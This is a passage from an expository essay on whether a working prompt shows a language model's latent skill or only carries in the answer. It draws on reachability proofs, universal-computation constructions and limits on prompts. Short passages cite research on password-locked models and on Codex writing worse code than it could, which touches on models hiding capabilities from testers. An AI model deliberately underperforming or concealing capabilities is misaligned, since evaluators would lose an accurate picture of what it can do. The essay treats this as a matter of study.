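# What a successful prompt shows about a language model: latent skill, or an answer carried in by the prompt

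## What a successful prompt might show, and the terms needed to say it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. The text it receives is the prompt, and the wording of the prompt can decide whether the continuation contains a right or wrong answer. People look for better prompts, by hand or with software, and often find one that lets a model solve a problem it had failed. The model may have had the skill all along, or the prompt may have taught it something or contained the answer. Proofs and experiments have established that a suitable prompt can draw a very wide range of outputs from a language model, so the existence of a prompt that works does little to show which of these happened.

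Take the product 347 × 628, which is 217,916. Multiplying three-digit numbers is routine with pencil and paper, yet hard for a small language model that has to write the result straight off. Suppose that each of these prompts leads a model to the right answer:

- "347 × 628 ="
- "What is 347 × 628? Work through it in steps before you answer."
- An explanation of long multiplication, with a worked example on two other numbers, followed by the question.
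- "347 × 628 = 217,916. Repeat the answer."

The plain request contains only the question, so a model that answers correctly either calculated the product or had memorised it. The request for steps contains no arithmetic either. If it succeeds where the plain request fails, this suggests that the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) already held an ability that its ordinary behaviour did not show. Such an ability is a latent skill, and bringing it out without adding to it is elicitation. If the model lacked the method of long multiplication and can apply it to new products once the prompt explains it, that is teaching by prompt. The instruction to repeat the answer contains the solution to one particular problem, which makes it an encoded answer. It would work on a model that cannot multiply at all, and if someone changed the number to 217,917, the model would presumably repeat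 that.

A prompt can also encode the answer less openly. It could ask for the whole number just below 217,917, or it could be a string of gibberish that a search program kept because the model output 217,916 after it. Nobody wrote the answer into the gibberish, but the program checked the model's output for each candidate string against the answer, so the choice of string depends on the answer.

Real cases are harder to sort than these four. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, asked a model for 473 × 45 and got 21,385, which is 100 too high. They then put a long explanation before the same question, covering how to split a number into digits, the table of single-digit products, how to add up a list, and a worked example, 184 × 67. With that, the model reached the correct answer, 21,285. This seems closer to elicitation than to teaching, because the failed reply had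 already set out the standard method and got both partial products right, going wrong only in adding them. The explanation probably led the model to work in smaller steps. It did not always help. For 874 × 25, the plain request produced the right answer, 21,850, and the version with the explanation produced 6,128.

### Tokens, decoding and kinds of prompt

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letter by letter. Tokens are units from a fixed vocabulary, and each is a word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. Developers commonly build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which Baptista and colleagues illustrate with the string abcababc. The most frequent neighbouring pair is ab, so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, d, and the string becomes dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. On a large body of English text,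 the procedure produces tens of thousands of tokens, and most common words get their own token.

The vocabulary affects arithmetic. In Llama 3, a model family from Meta, 347 is a single token, while the Qwen models from Alibaba split it into three tokens, one for each digit, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day point out in *Close enough?* (2026). The size of the vocabulary also determines how many possible prompts there are to search. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens.

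Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should come out as a likely next token, and once "Charles" stands in the text, "Darwin". For a prompt x and an output made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole output is the product of the single steps:

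P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token the model writes becomes part of the model's input for the next one. A request to work in steps can therefore change the result, because the model writes out the partial products and does not have to get from the question to the final digits in one go.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so a given prompt always produces the same output. Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens, and greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of zero. Theorists like greedy decoding because it gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a prompt produces a particular output. It can also mislead. Baptista and colleagues found that greedy decoding gave a wrong product for 378 × 64 on the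 plain request, but four of five replies sampled from the same request at a temperature of 0.5 were right.

A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while only its input changes. Fine-tuning, in contrast, adjusts the weights through further training. Examples or explanations in a prompt can improve a frozen model's performance on a task, which researchers call in-context learning. Jurafsky and Martin note that only the context and the activations change, activations being the temporary numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The improvement therefore lasts only while the prompt is present.

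All the prompts so far are hard prompts, made of ordinary tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, but one can also skip the tokens and feed in vectors directly. These vectors form a soft prompt, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that they need not correspond to any word. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) computed soft prompts for frozen models by backpropagation, the procedure that ordinarily trains the weights. Soft prompts made this way can incorporate information from any number of labelled examples, so when one works, there is more reason to suspect teaching or encoding than when a short instruction in plain English works. Software can also search for hard prompts. A prompt optimiser is any algorithm that searches for a prompt that scores well on a chosen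 target.

### A prompt for each answer, or one prompt for many problems

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) call an output reachable if, for a given model and starting text, some prompt makes the model produce it. They exclude the trivial case in which the user writes the output in the model's place, but their definition still allows a prompt that tells the model to repeat the output.

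Write M(p, x) for the output of a frozen model M, under greedy decoding, when it receives prompt p together with problem x. The claim that everything is reachable then reads:

For every output y there is a prompt p such that M(p, x) = y.

In this sentence the output comes first, and the prompt may depend on it. The claim that a model can be brought to multiply has the opposite order:

There is a prompt p such that for every problem x, M(p, x) is the correct answer to x.

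Here someone has to fix the prompt first, and it must then serve for whatever problem comes along. (In practice one would settle for nearly every problem.)

There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 810,000 ordered pairs to multiply. Suppose that every output is reachable for some model. Then each pair has a prompt that makes the model output the right product, and with a catalogue of these 810,000 prompts, the model would score 100%. It might still be unable to multiply, because the prompts can supply the answers. The entry for 347 × 628 could be "Repeat 217,916", and whoever compiles the catalogue has to know the products already. A second catalogue would make the same model get all 810,000 wrong, and nobody would take that as proof that it can't multiply.

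Bolton and colleagues held the prompt fixed instead. They gave several small models only the two numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign, used greedy decoding, and allowed at most ten new tokens. On a random 3,000 of the 810,000 pairs, Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% right and Google's Gemma-4-E2B got 2.6%. That prompt could not have supplied the products, so the 26.5% reflects the model's own skill. It is a lower bound, because ten tokens leave no room for written working and another fixed prompt might do better. Wrong answers can also show partial skill. Across all the problem sizes in the study, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a prompt that corrects one may need to supply only part of the answer.

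A prompt can meet the second condition by encoding alone. One enormous prompt could contain the full table of three-digit products, more than four million digits of answers, and a paragraph could hold the answers to a short list of problems. This is one reason to consider a prompt's description length, the number of bits needed to write it down under an agreed code. A one-line instruction is too short to encode 810,000 products. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a finite set of questions with their answers and requires a single prompt for the whole set, as the second condition does. But it also allows a set with only one question, and then finding a prompt for that answer is the same as finding a prompt for the task. Success on a single problem is therefore weak evidence of skill, however hard the problem. Success on held-out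 problems, which played no part in finding or choosing the prompt, is stronger evidence.

### Could not, or did not

In practice, the question is usually how to interpret a failure. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports a multiplication test that counted an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 14.2% of the problems correctly at its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% at its maximal setting. Someone who had seen only the lower figure might have concluded that the model could not multiply long numbers. The experiment varied the amount of reasoning, not the wording of the prompt, but a failure under one wording can mislead in the same way.

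That mistake is serious in safety testing because developers have to know which dangerous things a model can do. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, warn that simple prompting often fails to bring out a model's full capabilities. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting from teaching in fine-tuning, for a reason that also applies to prompts. Bringing out a latent ability may take very little data and computing power, so people with few resources could do it, whereas teaching the model a new ability is harder. The two situations can look identical from behaviour alone. The opposite error matters too, because a tester who accepts an encoded answer credits the model with the tester's own knowledge.

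*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, tries to define the distinction. In an appendix on alignment, it calls a model capable of a task if the model has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform it. A model meets this definition if people can get it to do the task by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, by altering the model's internals, or by some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". A model also meets it if it is capable of a second task that cannot be done without the first.

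Chen and colleagues needed the definition because they suspected that Codex was writing worse code than it could. To check, they put three solved examples before each of 158 programming problems, either all correct or all with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model did better after correct examples, they concluded that it had been capable of better code throughout.

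The experiment deals with the proviso about adding new capabilities better than the definition does. The experimenters drew the examples at random from 30 problems, leaving out the one the model was about to solve, so the clean examples could not contain its solution. The prompts differed from problem to problem, but one rule generated them all without regard to the answer, which is enough for a prompt to count as fixed in advance. The definition gives no way to tell whether a prompt has drawn on a latent ability or added a new one, so anyone who applies it must already know. According to a footnote, the definition of misalignment built on it has "various problems and subtleties", and later proposals have tried to supply such a test.

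A year before the Codex paper, the writer Gwern Branwen made a similar point more briefly. GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, was failing many of the tests people gave it, and Gwern (2020) reminded its users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that in the vast majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. In his essay *GPT 3*, he argues that the question is "whether any prompt works".

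Branwen is right that failed prompts can't prove a model lacks knowledge, since nobody can try 10⁴⁷ prompts. A successful prompt proves the model has the knowledge only if that knowledge did not come from the prompt and the right answer was not a lucky guess, which is a real risk when there are few possible answers. Taken literally, "whether any prompt works" is the reachability condition, and an instruction to repeat the answer satisfies it. Branwen had in mind prompts that a person writes to make a request clear, and for those it is often reasonable to assume that the knowledge came from the model. But some of his own advice makes that assumption less safe. When GPT-3 keeps drifting off, he suggests writing the first few words or the first sentence of the desired output, and he remarks that the longer a prompt gets, the more it resembles training. Two opening sentences of a literary parody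 leave nearly all the work to the model, but starting the answer to 347 × 628 with "217," leaves it only three digits to produce.

Branwen also mentions that a prompt can tell GPT-3 not to answer nonsense questions. Another user had found a prompt that made the model answer them with "Yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried a variant with three added examples and the option of answering "I don't know", and he reported every question he ran. GPT-3 answered "Yo be real" to some meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. A prompt that makes a model reject more questions will make it reject more nonsense questions, whether or not the model can tell nonsense from sense.

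## Proofs that prompts can make a model compute almost anything

The word "reachable" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft on autopilot, into a desired state. Bhargava and colleagues applied its definitions to language models, which gives a precise meaning to the claim that every output has a prompt that produces it. Other proofs go further and show that a single prompt can make a suitable network compute a chosen function on every input, even if the network's weights are random.

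### Prompting as a control problem

In this framework, the state of a language model is the whole sequence of tokens so far. Each time step adds one token. The user can supply it as the control input, or supply nothing and let the model generate it. The output is the last r tokens, where the user chooses r.

Suppose the text x₀ is "347 × 628 =" and the user can put a prompt in front of it. The reachable set R(x₀) contains every output that some prompt makes the model itself generate straight after x₀. The model is output controllable if R(x₀) contains every possible token sequence for every x₀.

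Nobody can test a real model for this, because there are infinitely many sequences. Bhargava and colleagues therefore define a weaker property that experiments can estimate. Take a data set of pairs (x₀, y), a maximum prompt length k and a tolerated failure rate ε. The model is k-ε controllable on that data set if

Pr[ y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀) ] ≤ ε

where (x₀, y) is a pair drawn from the data set and Rᵏ(x₀) is the set of outputs reachable with at most k prompt tokens. With k = 10 and ε = 0.03, at least 97% of the pairs have a prompt of ten tokens or fewer that works, which is about the rate they measured for the next token in Wikipedia passages.

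All these definitions let the prompt depend on the answer, as in the catalogue with a separate prompt for each three-digit product. Controllability therefore measures how easily prompts can steer a model, and a high score on a data set of correct products would be no sign that the model can multiply. (Full controllability is also a lot to ask. The same paper proves a limit on what k tokens can do to a single attention layer, and *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that some common network components have outputs that no input produces.)

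### One transformer that runs any program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved a result that puts the prompt first. It concerns the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They showed that there is a single transformer M, of finite size, for which the following holds:

For every computable function φ there is a prompt p such that for every input x, M(p, x) = φ(x).

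A computable function is one that a computer program can calculate, given enough time and memory. The prompt depends on the function, but it has to work for all inputs, however long. Multiplication is computable, so one prompt makes this transformer multiply any two whole numbers correctly. The model may write as many intermediate tokens as it needs before the answer.

Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer's weights, rather than training them, so that it carries out programs in a very simple programming language. A program works on two tapes, rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and each tape has a head that points at one cell. An instruction can move a head one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another line if the current cell holds a particular value, or halt. On the tape, an input digit of 0 becomes 10 and a 1 becomes 11, so that 00 can stand for a blank.

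Eight lines are enough to turn every 0 in the input into a 1 and every 1 into a 0:

1. Move right.
2. If the cell holds 1, go to line 5.
3. Write 1.
4. If the cell holds 1, go to line 6.
5. Write 0.
6. Move right.
7. If the cell holds 1, go to line 1.
8. Halt.

The head starts on the first cell of the first digit. Line 1 moves it to the cell with the digit's value, and lines 2 to 5 flip that value. Line 4 always jumps, because line 3 has just written a 1. Line 6 moves the head to the next digit, and line 7 repeats the procedure if there is another digit. The program works for an input of any length, and as a prompt it takes 24 tokens. The vocabulary has only 23 tokens because each jump is encoded as a tally, with three plus signs meaning three lines ahead. Giving each line number its own token would require an infinite vocabulary, since line numbers could be arbitrarily large.

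The transformer has no tape, so it writes a log of the steps it has carried out, usually one token per step, and works out the state of the tapes from the log. For example, a head's position is the number of moves right minus the number of moves left. The network looks up earlier steps through attention, which combines information from different positions in the text. Attention computes averages, but a head's position is a sum, so the network computes the average together with the factor 1/(number of steps) and rescales the pair to length one, which cancels the factor. Logic is easier because if u and v are each 0 or 1, then "u and v" equals u + v − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and networks routinely compute such expressions.

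A fixed procedure encodes the input x in the same form, as a log of imaginary steps that write x on the tape, followed by an imaginary jump to the first line of the program. When the program halts, the model writes the result between two markers, and another fixed procedure extracts it. The transformer is in effect an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the prompt holds the program it runs.

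Qiu and colleagues also explain why their theorem is not trivial. The transformer can't have memorised every computable function, because there are infinitely many and its size is finite. The prompt can't contain all the answers, because it is also finite and a function can have infinitely many inputs. The two fixed procedures can't be doing the calculation either, because they run in time proportional to the lengths of the input and output, and some functions provably take longer.

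The argument about the prompt depends on having infinitely many inputs. A benchmark has a finite number of questions, and so does three-digit multiplication, for which a long enough prompt could list every product. The theorem shows that a prompt can contain a method when listing the answers is impossible, but it can't be used to tell whether a prompt that works on a finite test contains a method or a list of answers.

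Running programs like this takes moderate resources. If a calculation takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, the transformer needs on the order of t log t intermediate tokens. For an input of length n, the numbers inside the network need about log(n + t) bits of precision, so the proof relies on an idealised network whose precision grows with the problem. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single fixed transformer with finite precision can't do even simple arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that fixed precision can be enough if the context window (the stretch of text the transformer can take in at once) grows with the memory a calculation uses, though it needn't grow with the number of steps. Each extension of the window also requires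 adjusting the part of the network that encodes token positions. These restrictions make little difference to the argument for problems of limited size, which include any actual test.

### A prompt for a network with random weights

The interpreter proof needs carefully designed weights. Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025) also use designed weights in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, but their soft prompt describes a second, "virtual" neural network, which a small transformer emulates layer by layer. A prompt length on the order of ε^(−p/(2β)) is enough to approximate a function of p variables with β continuous derivatives to within an error ε. By this formula, making the error ten times smaller for eight variables and two derivatives would take about 100 times as many tokens. Several earlier proofs establish similar results for less smooth functions. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025)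 caution in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* that one of these earlier proofs does not show that anyone could learn the prompt in practice.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, object that these proofs rely on particular weights, which training may never produce. They instead use a transformer with one attention layer whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, without design or training. They prove that, with probability one, soft prompts can make such a network approximate any function of a given smoothness as closely as desired.

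The prompt makes the network imitate a statistical method from 1964, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Suppose we want to estimate a function f at a point x, and all we have is n stored pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is the value of f at xᵢ, possibly with some noise. The estimator takes a weighted average of the stored values and gives more weight to points close to x:

K(x) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

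The bandwidth h determines how quickly the weights fall off with distance. With three stored pairs, (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and h = 0.5, the weights at x = 2.1 are about 0.09, 0.98 and 0.20, and the estimate is 4.57. The second number in each pair is the square of the first, and the square of 2.1 is 4.41, so the estimate is fairly close even though the method never squares 2.1.

Attention has almost the same form. For a query x and prompt vectors p₁ to pₙ, the output is a weighted average of values, one from each prompt vector. The weight of pᵢ is the exponential of a score that depends on x and pᵢ. To make the two averages agree, Hsu and Lai expand the squared distance:

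−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h² = −‖x‖² / 2h² + x·xᵢ / h² − ‖xᵢ‖² / 2h²

The first term on the right is the same for every stored pair, so it cancels when the estimator divides by the sum of the weights. What remains is a part that multiplies x and a part that doesn't, and an attention score consists of two such parts as well. Each prompt vector pᵢ therefore has to meet three conditions:

- The part of its score that multiplies x must be xᵢ/h².
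- The constant part must be −‖xᵢ‖²/2h² + β.
- Its value must be yᵢ.

The network also attends to the query itself, which adds an unwanted term to the average. Adding β to the score of every prompt vector reduces this term's weight relative to theirs by a factor of e^β.

If x consists of m numbers, the conditions are m + 2 linear equations in the entries of pᵢ. If pᵢ has at least m + 2 entries, random weights make these equations independent with probability one, much as two random lines in a plane are almost never parallel. Independent equations have a solution, and solving them gives the prompt without search or training.

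How good the approximation is depends on the smoothness of f. The theorem assumes that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^α for some constant L and some α between 0 and 1, with 1 allowed. This is called Hölder continuity, and a larger α means a smoother function. If the inputs can vary in d independent directions, the expected squared error is, apart from logarithmic factors, on the order of

n^(−2α/(2α + d))

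The prompt needs one token for each stored pair, so n is also its length. With α = 1 and d = 2, the error falls as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many tokens. With d = 10, the same reduction takes about a million times as many. Up to the logarithmic factors, no other method of estimating such functions from noisy samples has a better guaranteed rate. The entries of the prompt vectors must also grow, roughly as n^(2/(2α + d)) for a network of given width. It is not known whether a shorter prompt could do as well, although the paper's experiments suggest that the construction is not the most efficient possible.

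This prompt depends on f and on the random weights but not on the query, so it passes the test of one prompt for many problems. It even gives good answers at points that are not among the stored pairs, as a prompt must to succeed on held-out problems. Yet the weights contain no skill at computing f. They were set at random before anyone chose f, and another prompt would make the same network approximate −f equally well. All the information about f came from whoever supplied the values yᵢ, which the third condition puts directly into the prompt.

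A fixed prompt can thus succeed on new problems by carrying answers to similar ones, as long as similar problems have similar answers. Multiplication problems with nearby factors have nearby products, so a kernel average over enough stored products would give a reasonable estimate of 347 × 628, but it would rarely get all six digits right. Averaging stored answers is a weaker explanation for exact answers to problems far from any stored example.

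### The waterfall that plays chess

Philosophers of mind have debated a more extreme version of this problem. Some claim that a waterfall can be said to compute anything, including good chess moves, so what a system computes depends on the observer who interprets it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets out the argument and a reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

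The laws of physics take each initial state of the waterfall to a final state, and if those laws are reversible, different initial states lead to different final states. Suppose an observer numbers n initial states from 1 to n. For any rearrangement σ of those numbers, the observer can label the final state reached from state i as σ(i), and the waterfall then "computes" σ. With a suitable numbering of chess positions and moves, σ could be a chess program.

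To use the waterfall to play chess, Aaronson argues, a player would need an efficient procedure that turns a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall, and another that reads a good move off the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedures would solve the chess problem themselves, without really needing the waterfall. He conjectures that for any chess-playing algorithm that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar amounts of time and memory.

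Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has met the same difficulty. To identify the hardest problems among those that computers can solve in reasonable time, a natural definition counts a problem as one of the hardest if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. If the translator may use as much computing time as the problems themselves require, every problem meets this definition, because the translator can solve the original problem directly. The usual remedy is to allow only much weaker translators, such as ones with very little working memory. Aaronson suggests the same rule for the waterfall, so that calling its computation equivalent to chess is meaningful only if the translation is too weak to solve either problem by itself. The format of the input also matters, since factoring a number is trivial if the number arrives as a list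 of its prime factors.

With prompts, the translation is whatever turns a problem into the text the model receives. The catalogue of multiplication prompts clearly breaks the rule, and so does a program that searches for a new prompt for each question and checks the output against the answer. The proof by Qiu and colleagues satisfies the rule, since its translation of the input is too quick to perform a hard calculation.

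The random network is a less obvious case. The query enters through a simple fixed transformation that does nothing to solve the problem. All the work happens earlier, when someone collects values of f and builds the prompt. A rule about translating individual problems misses this work, but we can detect it with the idea behind Aaronson's conjecture, which is to remove the supposed computer and see what is lost. Without the network, anyone who has the stored pairs can calculate the kernel average directly, with no more work than the network does. By contrast, the program in the prompt still needs something to run it if the interpreter is removed.

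The best reply on behalf of the model relies on this difference. A system that can follow any program has a general skill, while a waterfall can't follow instructions at all, so it is odd to say that the system's weights contribute nothing when it multiplies correctly. Trained models can have this skill too, not just models with weights designed by theorists. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on a Lag system, a set of rules for reading symbols at one end of a string and adding new ones at the other. They proved that a system with 2,027 rules can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. With a single prompt and greedy decoding, Gemini applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

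*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports the same for a Llama 4 model and a system with 1,857 rules. An automated search found the prompt by trial and error, using feedback on the rules the model got wrong. The search had access to the test questions, which would normally be a weakness. It matters less here because the test covered all 1,857 rules, and those are the only steps the model ever has to carry out.

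The reply is right that such a model has a skill, but the skill is following rules. Each step of a Lag system consists of finding the right rule and writing down its result. Repeating these steps produces a general-purpose computer, and ordinary software around the model does some of the repeating. *Position* (2026), a paper on how transformers manage their context, stresses that the universality in such cases comes from changes to the surrounding system. In the experiment by Schuurmans and colleagues, for example, that system appends the model's output to the end of a long string and moves the context window along it. If a prompt contained a multiplication program for this machine, correct products would show that the model can carry out the steps reliably, but not that it knew how to multiply. Similarly, a phone that runs a chess program doesn't show that its processor was designed with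 any knowledge of chess.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* remarks that the prompt need not contain a program for the task. The transformer could instead simulate a machine that designs an algorithm for whatever problem it receives. The user would then supply only the problem, and the method would come from the weights, which is a strong case of latent skill. A machine that runs a program from the prompt and one that designs its own algorithm can both compute anything computable, so a proof of universality does not distinguish them. Telling them apart requires checking how much of the method is in the prompt.

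## Proofs of what prompts cannot do

A prompt made of ordinary tokens can hold only a limited amount of information, and counting the possible prompts gives the limit. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ prompts of exactly k tokens, and including shorter ones adds very little. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces one output, so for a given model and question, prompts of up to k tokens can produce at most about Vᵏ different outputs, whatever happens inside the network.

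Nearly all long strings have no short prompt that produces them, because there are far more long strings than short prompts. Bhargava and colleagues give the vocabulary of the Falcon models as 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, so one token carries at most 16 bits and a prompt of ten tokens carries at most 160. There are 65,536ⁿ possible outputs of n tokens. Even if each prompt of up to ten tokens produced a different output, those prompts could reach only about one in 65,536 of the outputs with eleven tokens, and about one in 10⁴⁸ of those with 20.

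Some short prompts can produce long outputs, such as "Count from 1 to 1,000". A counting argument limits how many outputs short prompts can produce, but not which ones, and correct answers are not typical strings. A prompt that specifies an arbitrary six-digit answer for each of the 810,000 products of three-digit numbers needs about 20 bits per answer, or about a million tokens in all. The correct products need far less, because one short program computes them all. If a model gets them all right after a prompt of 100 tokens, which holds at most 1,600 bits, the method must be in the prompt or in the weights. Counting can't show whether the prompt supplied the answer to a single product, because two tokens can hold the whole answer.

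The limit also applies when outputs are sampled. The probabilities of all outputs after a given prompt sum to one, so at most two outputs can each have a probability of one half or more. Yu and colleagues prove a version of the bound for sampled outputs.

In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) consider a model that has to infer the task from the prompt. If the possible tasks differ in more ways than the prompt can express, some different tasks produce the same prompt, and the model can't solve them all. In their example, a patient's pain can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Even a perfect model can do no better than assume the middle of the reported interval, which leaves a typical error of about 0.03. A more detailed report would remove this error, so this kind of failure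 is due to the prompt and not to the model's lack of skill.

Soft prompts escape the count, because a vector can take infinitely many values. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, designed a transformer that outputs any chosen sequence of N tokens after a single soft token. If the tokens of the sequence have the numbers Y₁ to Y_N in the vocabulary, the soft token is the vector

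((Y₁ − 1)/V, …, (Y_N − 1)/V)

This is the answer itself, written as fractions, and the network only has to read it off. In trained models, the difference between ordinary and soft tokens is smaller. LLaMA-7B gave 24,426 different completions when prompted with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn. A non-exhaustive search that varied one soft token found 46,812 different ten-token outputs. On a real computer, a soft token can also hold only so much information, although the limit is high. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers holds 12,288 bits.

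### Limits inside an attention layer

Counting takes no account of how a network works. Bhargava and colleagues' self-attention control theorem does, for a single attention layer. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average, with one part from the existing text and one from the prompt. Let Yᵢ be the output at position i without a prompt, and let Yᵢ⊥ be the part of it at right angles to the desired output. A prompt has to cancel Yᵢ⊥, and no prompt of k tokens can do so if

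‖Yᵢ⊥‖ > k γᵢ, with γᵢ = e^α σ M / gᵢ

Here M is the maximum length of a prompt vector, and σ is the largest factor by which the layer's value weights can stretch a vector. Before normalisation, one prompt vector can receive an attention weight of at most e^α, where α depends on the layer's other weights and the sizes of the vectors. The total weight on the existing text is gᵢ. Each prompt vector therefore contributes at most e^α σM, and the text contributes gᵢYᵢ. Comparing the two gives the bound.

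Suppose the output without a prompt is (3, 4) and the desired output points along the first axis, so that Yᵢ⊥ has length 4. If γᵢ is 0.5, no prompt of seven tokens or fewer can produce the desired output, and even eight may not be enough.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a whole model, because later layers can transform the result and a model only has to rank the right token first, not produce an exact vector. It requires a bound on the size of the prompt vectors, and since γᵢ contains an exponential, the theorem may rule out very little when that bound is large.

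Petrov and colleagues derive a different limit from the same averaging. They study prefix-tuning, which feeds freely chosen vectors into every layer, not just the first. It can do anything a soft or hard prompt can, so its limits apply to both. Suppose a position in the text gives three words attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a prefix attracts 40% of the attention, the weights become 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. The proportions stay the same, and with a prefix of one vector the layer's output changes from t to

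(1 − a) t + a v

where a is the share of attention that the prefix attracts and v is a fixed vector computed from it. Changing the weights, by contrast, can make the layer attend to different words altogether. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out and combine skills from training but may not be able to teach tasks that require new attention patterns.

They illustrate this with a small transformer that has a single attention head and was trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning all the weights made it sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning did not. Given the numbers 2, 6, 0, 1, 4, 6, 3, 0, 1, 2, the prefix-tuned network began its answer with 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 3.

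The limit is weaker in deeper networks. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that it applies only within a single layer, because a prefix in a lower layer changes the input to higher layers. In experiments on language models, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The prefix-tuned models still performed badly, so the paper looks for another cause. The sorting network's failure is weak evidence about large models because it had no higher layers through which a prefix could get around the limit.

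### Prompts that are too short or too long

Attention averages over the text, so the influence of one part tends to shrink as the rest grows. Yu and colleagues use this to derive limits on hard prompts of very different lengths.

A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. If the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, for example as the square root of the answer's length, then for long enough answers the prompt changes the average loss per token by less than any chosen amount. Yu and colleagues conclude that if a model can't solve a long task without a prompt, a short prompt probably won't help.

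The theorem supports less than that. If the average loss falls by only 0.01 per token, the probability of a 1,000-token answer rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The theorem also concerns one exact text. Most problems have many acceptable solutions, and asking the model to work in steps may lead it to write a different one. The length that counts as "long enough" depends on the model and could exceed that of any real answer.

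When a prompt is very long, the question has little influence on the answer. Yu and colleagues prove that beyond some length, which depends on the model, a prompt that produces a certain answer to one question produces it with nearly the same probability for any other question of the same length with the same last token. The proof requires the answer to be longer than the question. If N such questions have different answers, the average loss is at least about ln N, which is no better than picking one of the N answers at random. They infer that when a very long prompt leads a model to solve a mathematical problem, the prompt has probably encoded the answer. One can test this by changing the question and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

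Prompts whose length is proportional to the length of the answer avoid both problems, at least for some transformers. Yu and colleagues tested all three kinds of prompt on 90 questions from the 2023 to 2025 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly on its first attempt.

| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
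|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Request for a strict step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint condensed from the problem's solution | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| All 90 hints together | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The short request changed none of the totals, though it tended to delay the first mistake. This was only one wording, and the models may already have been working in steps without it.

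The hints raised the totals by 25 to 53 problems, but the hints came from the solutions and were about a tenth as long. For a problem with three logarithmic equations, the hint gave the substitution, the resulting linear equations and the expression to compute. The model still had to do the algebra, so the result shows some skill, but the prompt supplied most of the method.

With all 90 hints, every model did worse than with the right hint alone. One model applied a counting method from another problem's hint to the logarithm problem and answered 13 instead of the correct 33. But all four models solved many more problems than without a prompt. They were evidently using the questions to choose among the hints, so these prompts were far shorter than the length at which every question gets the same answer.

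### Deciding whether a prompt exists

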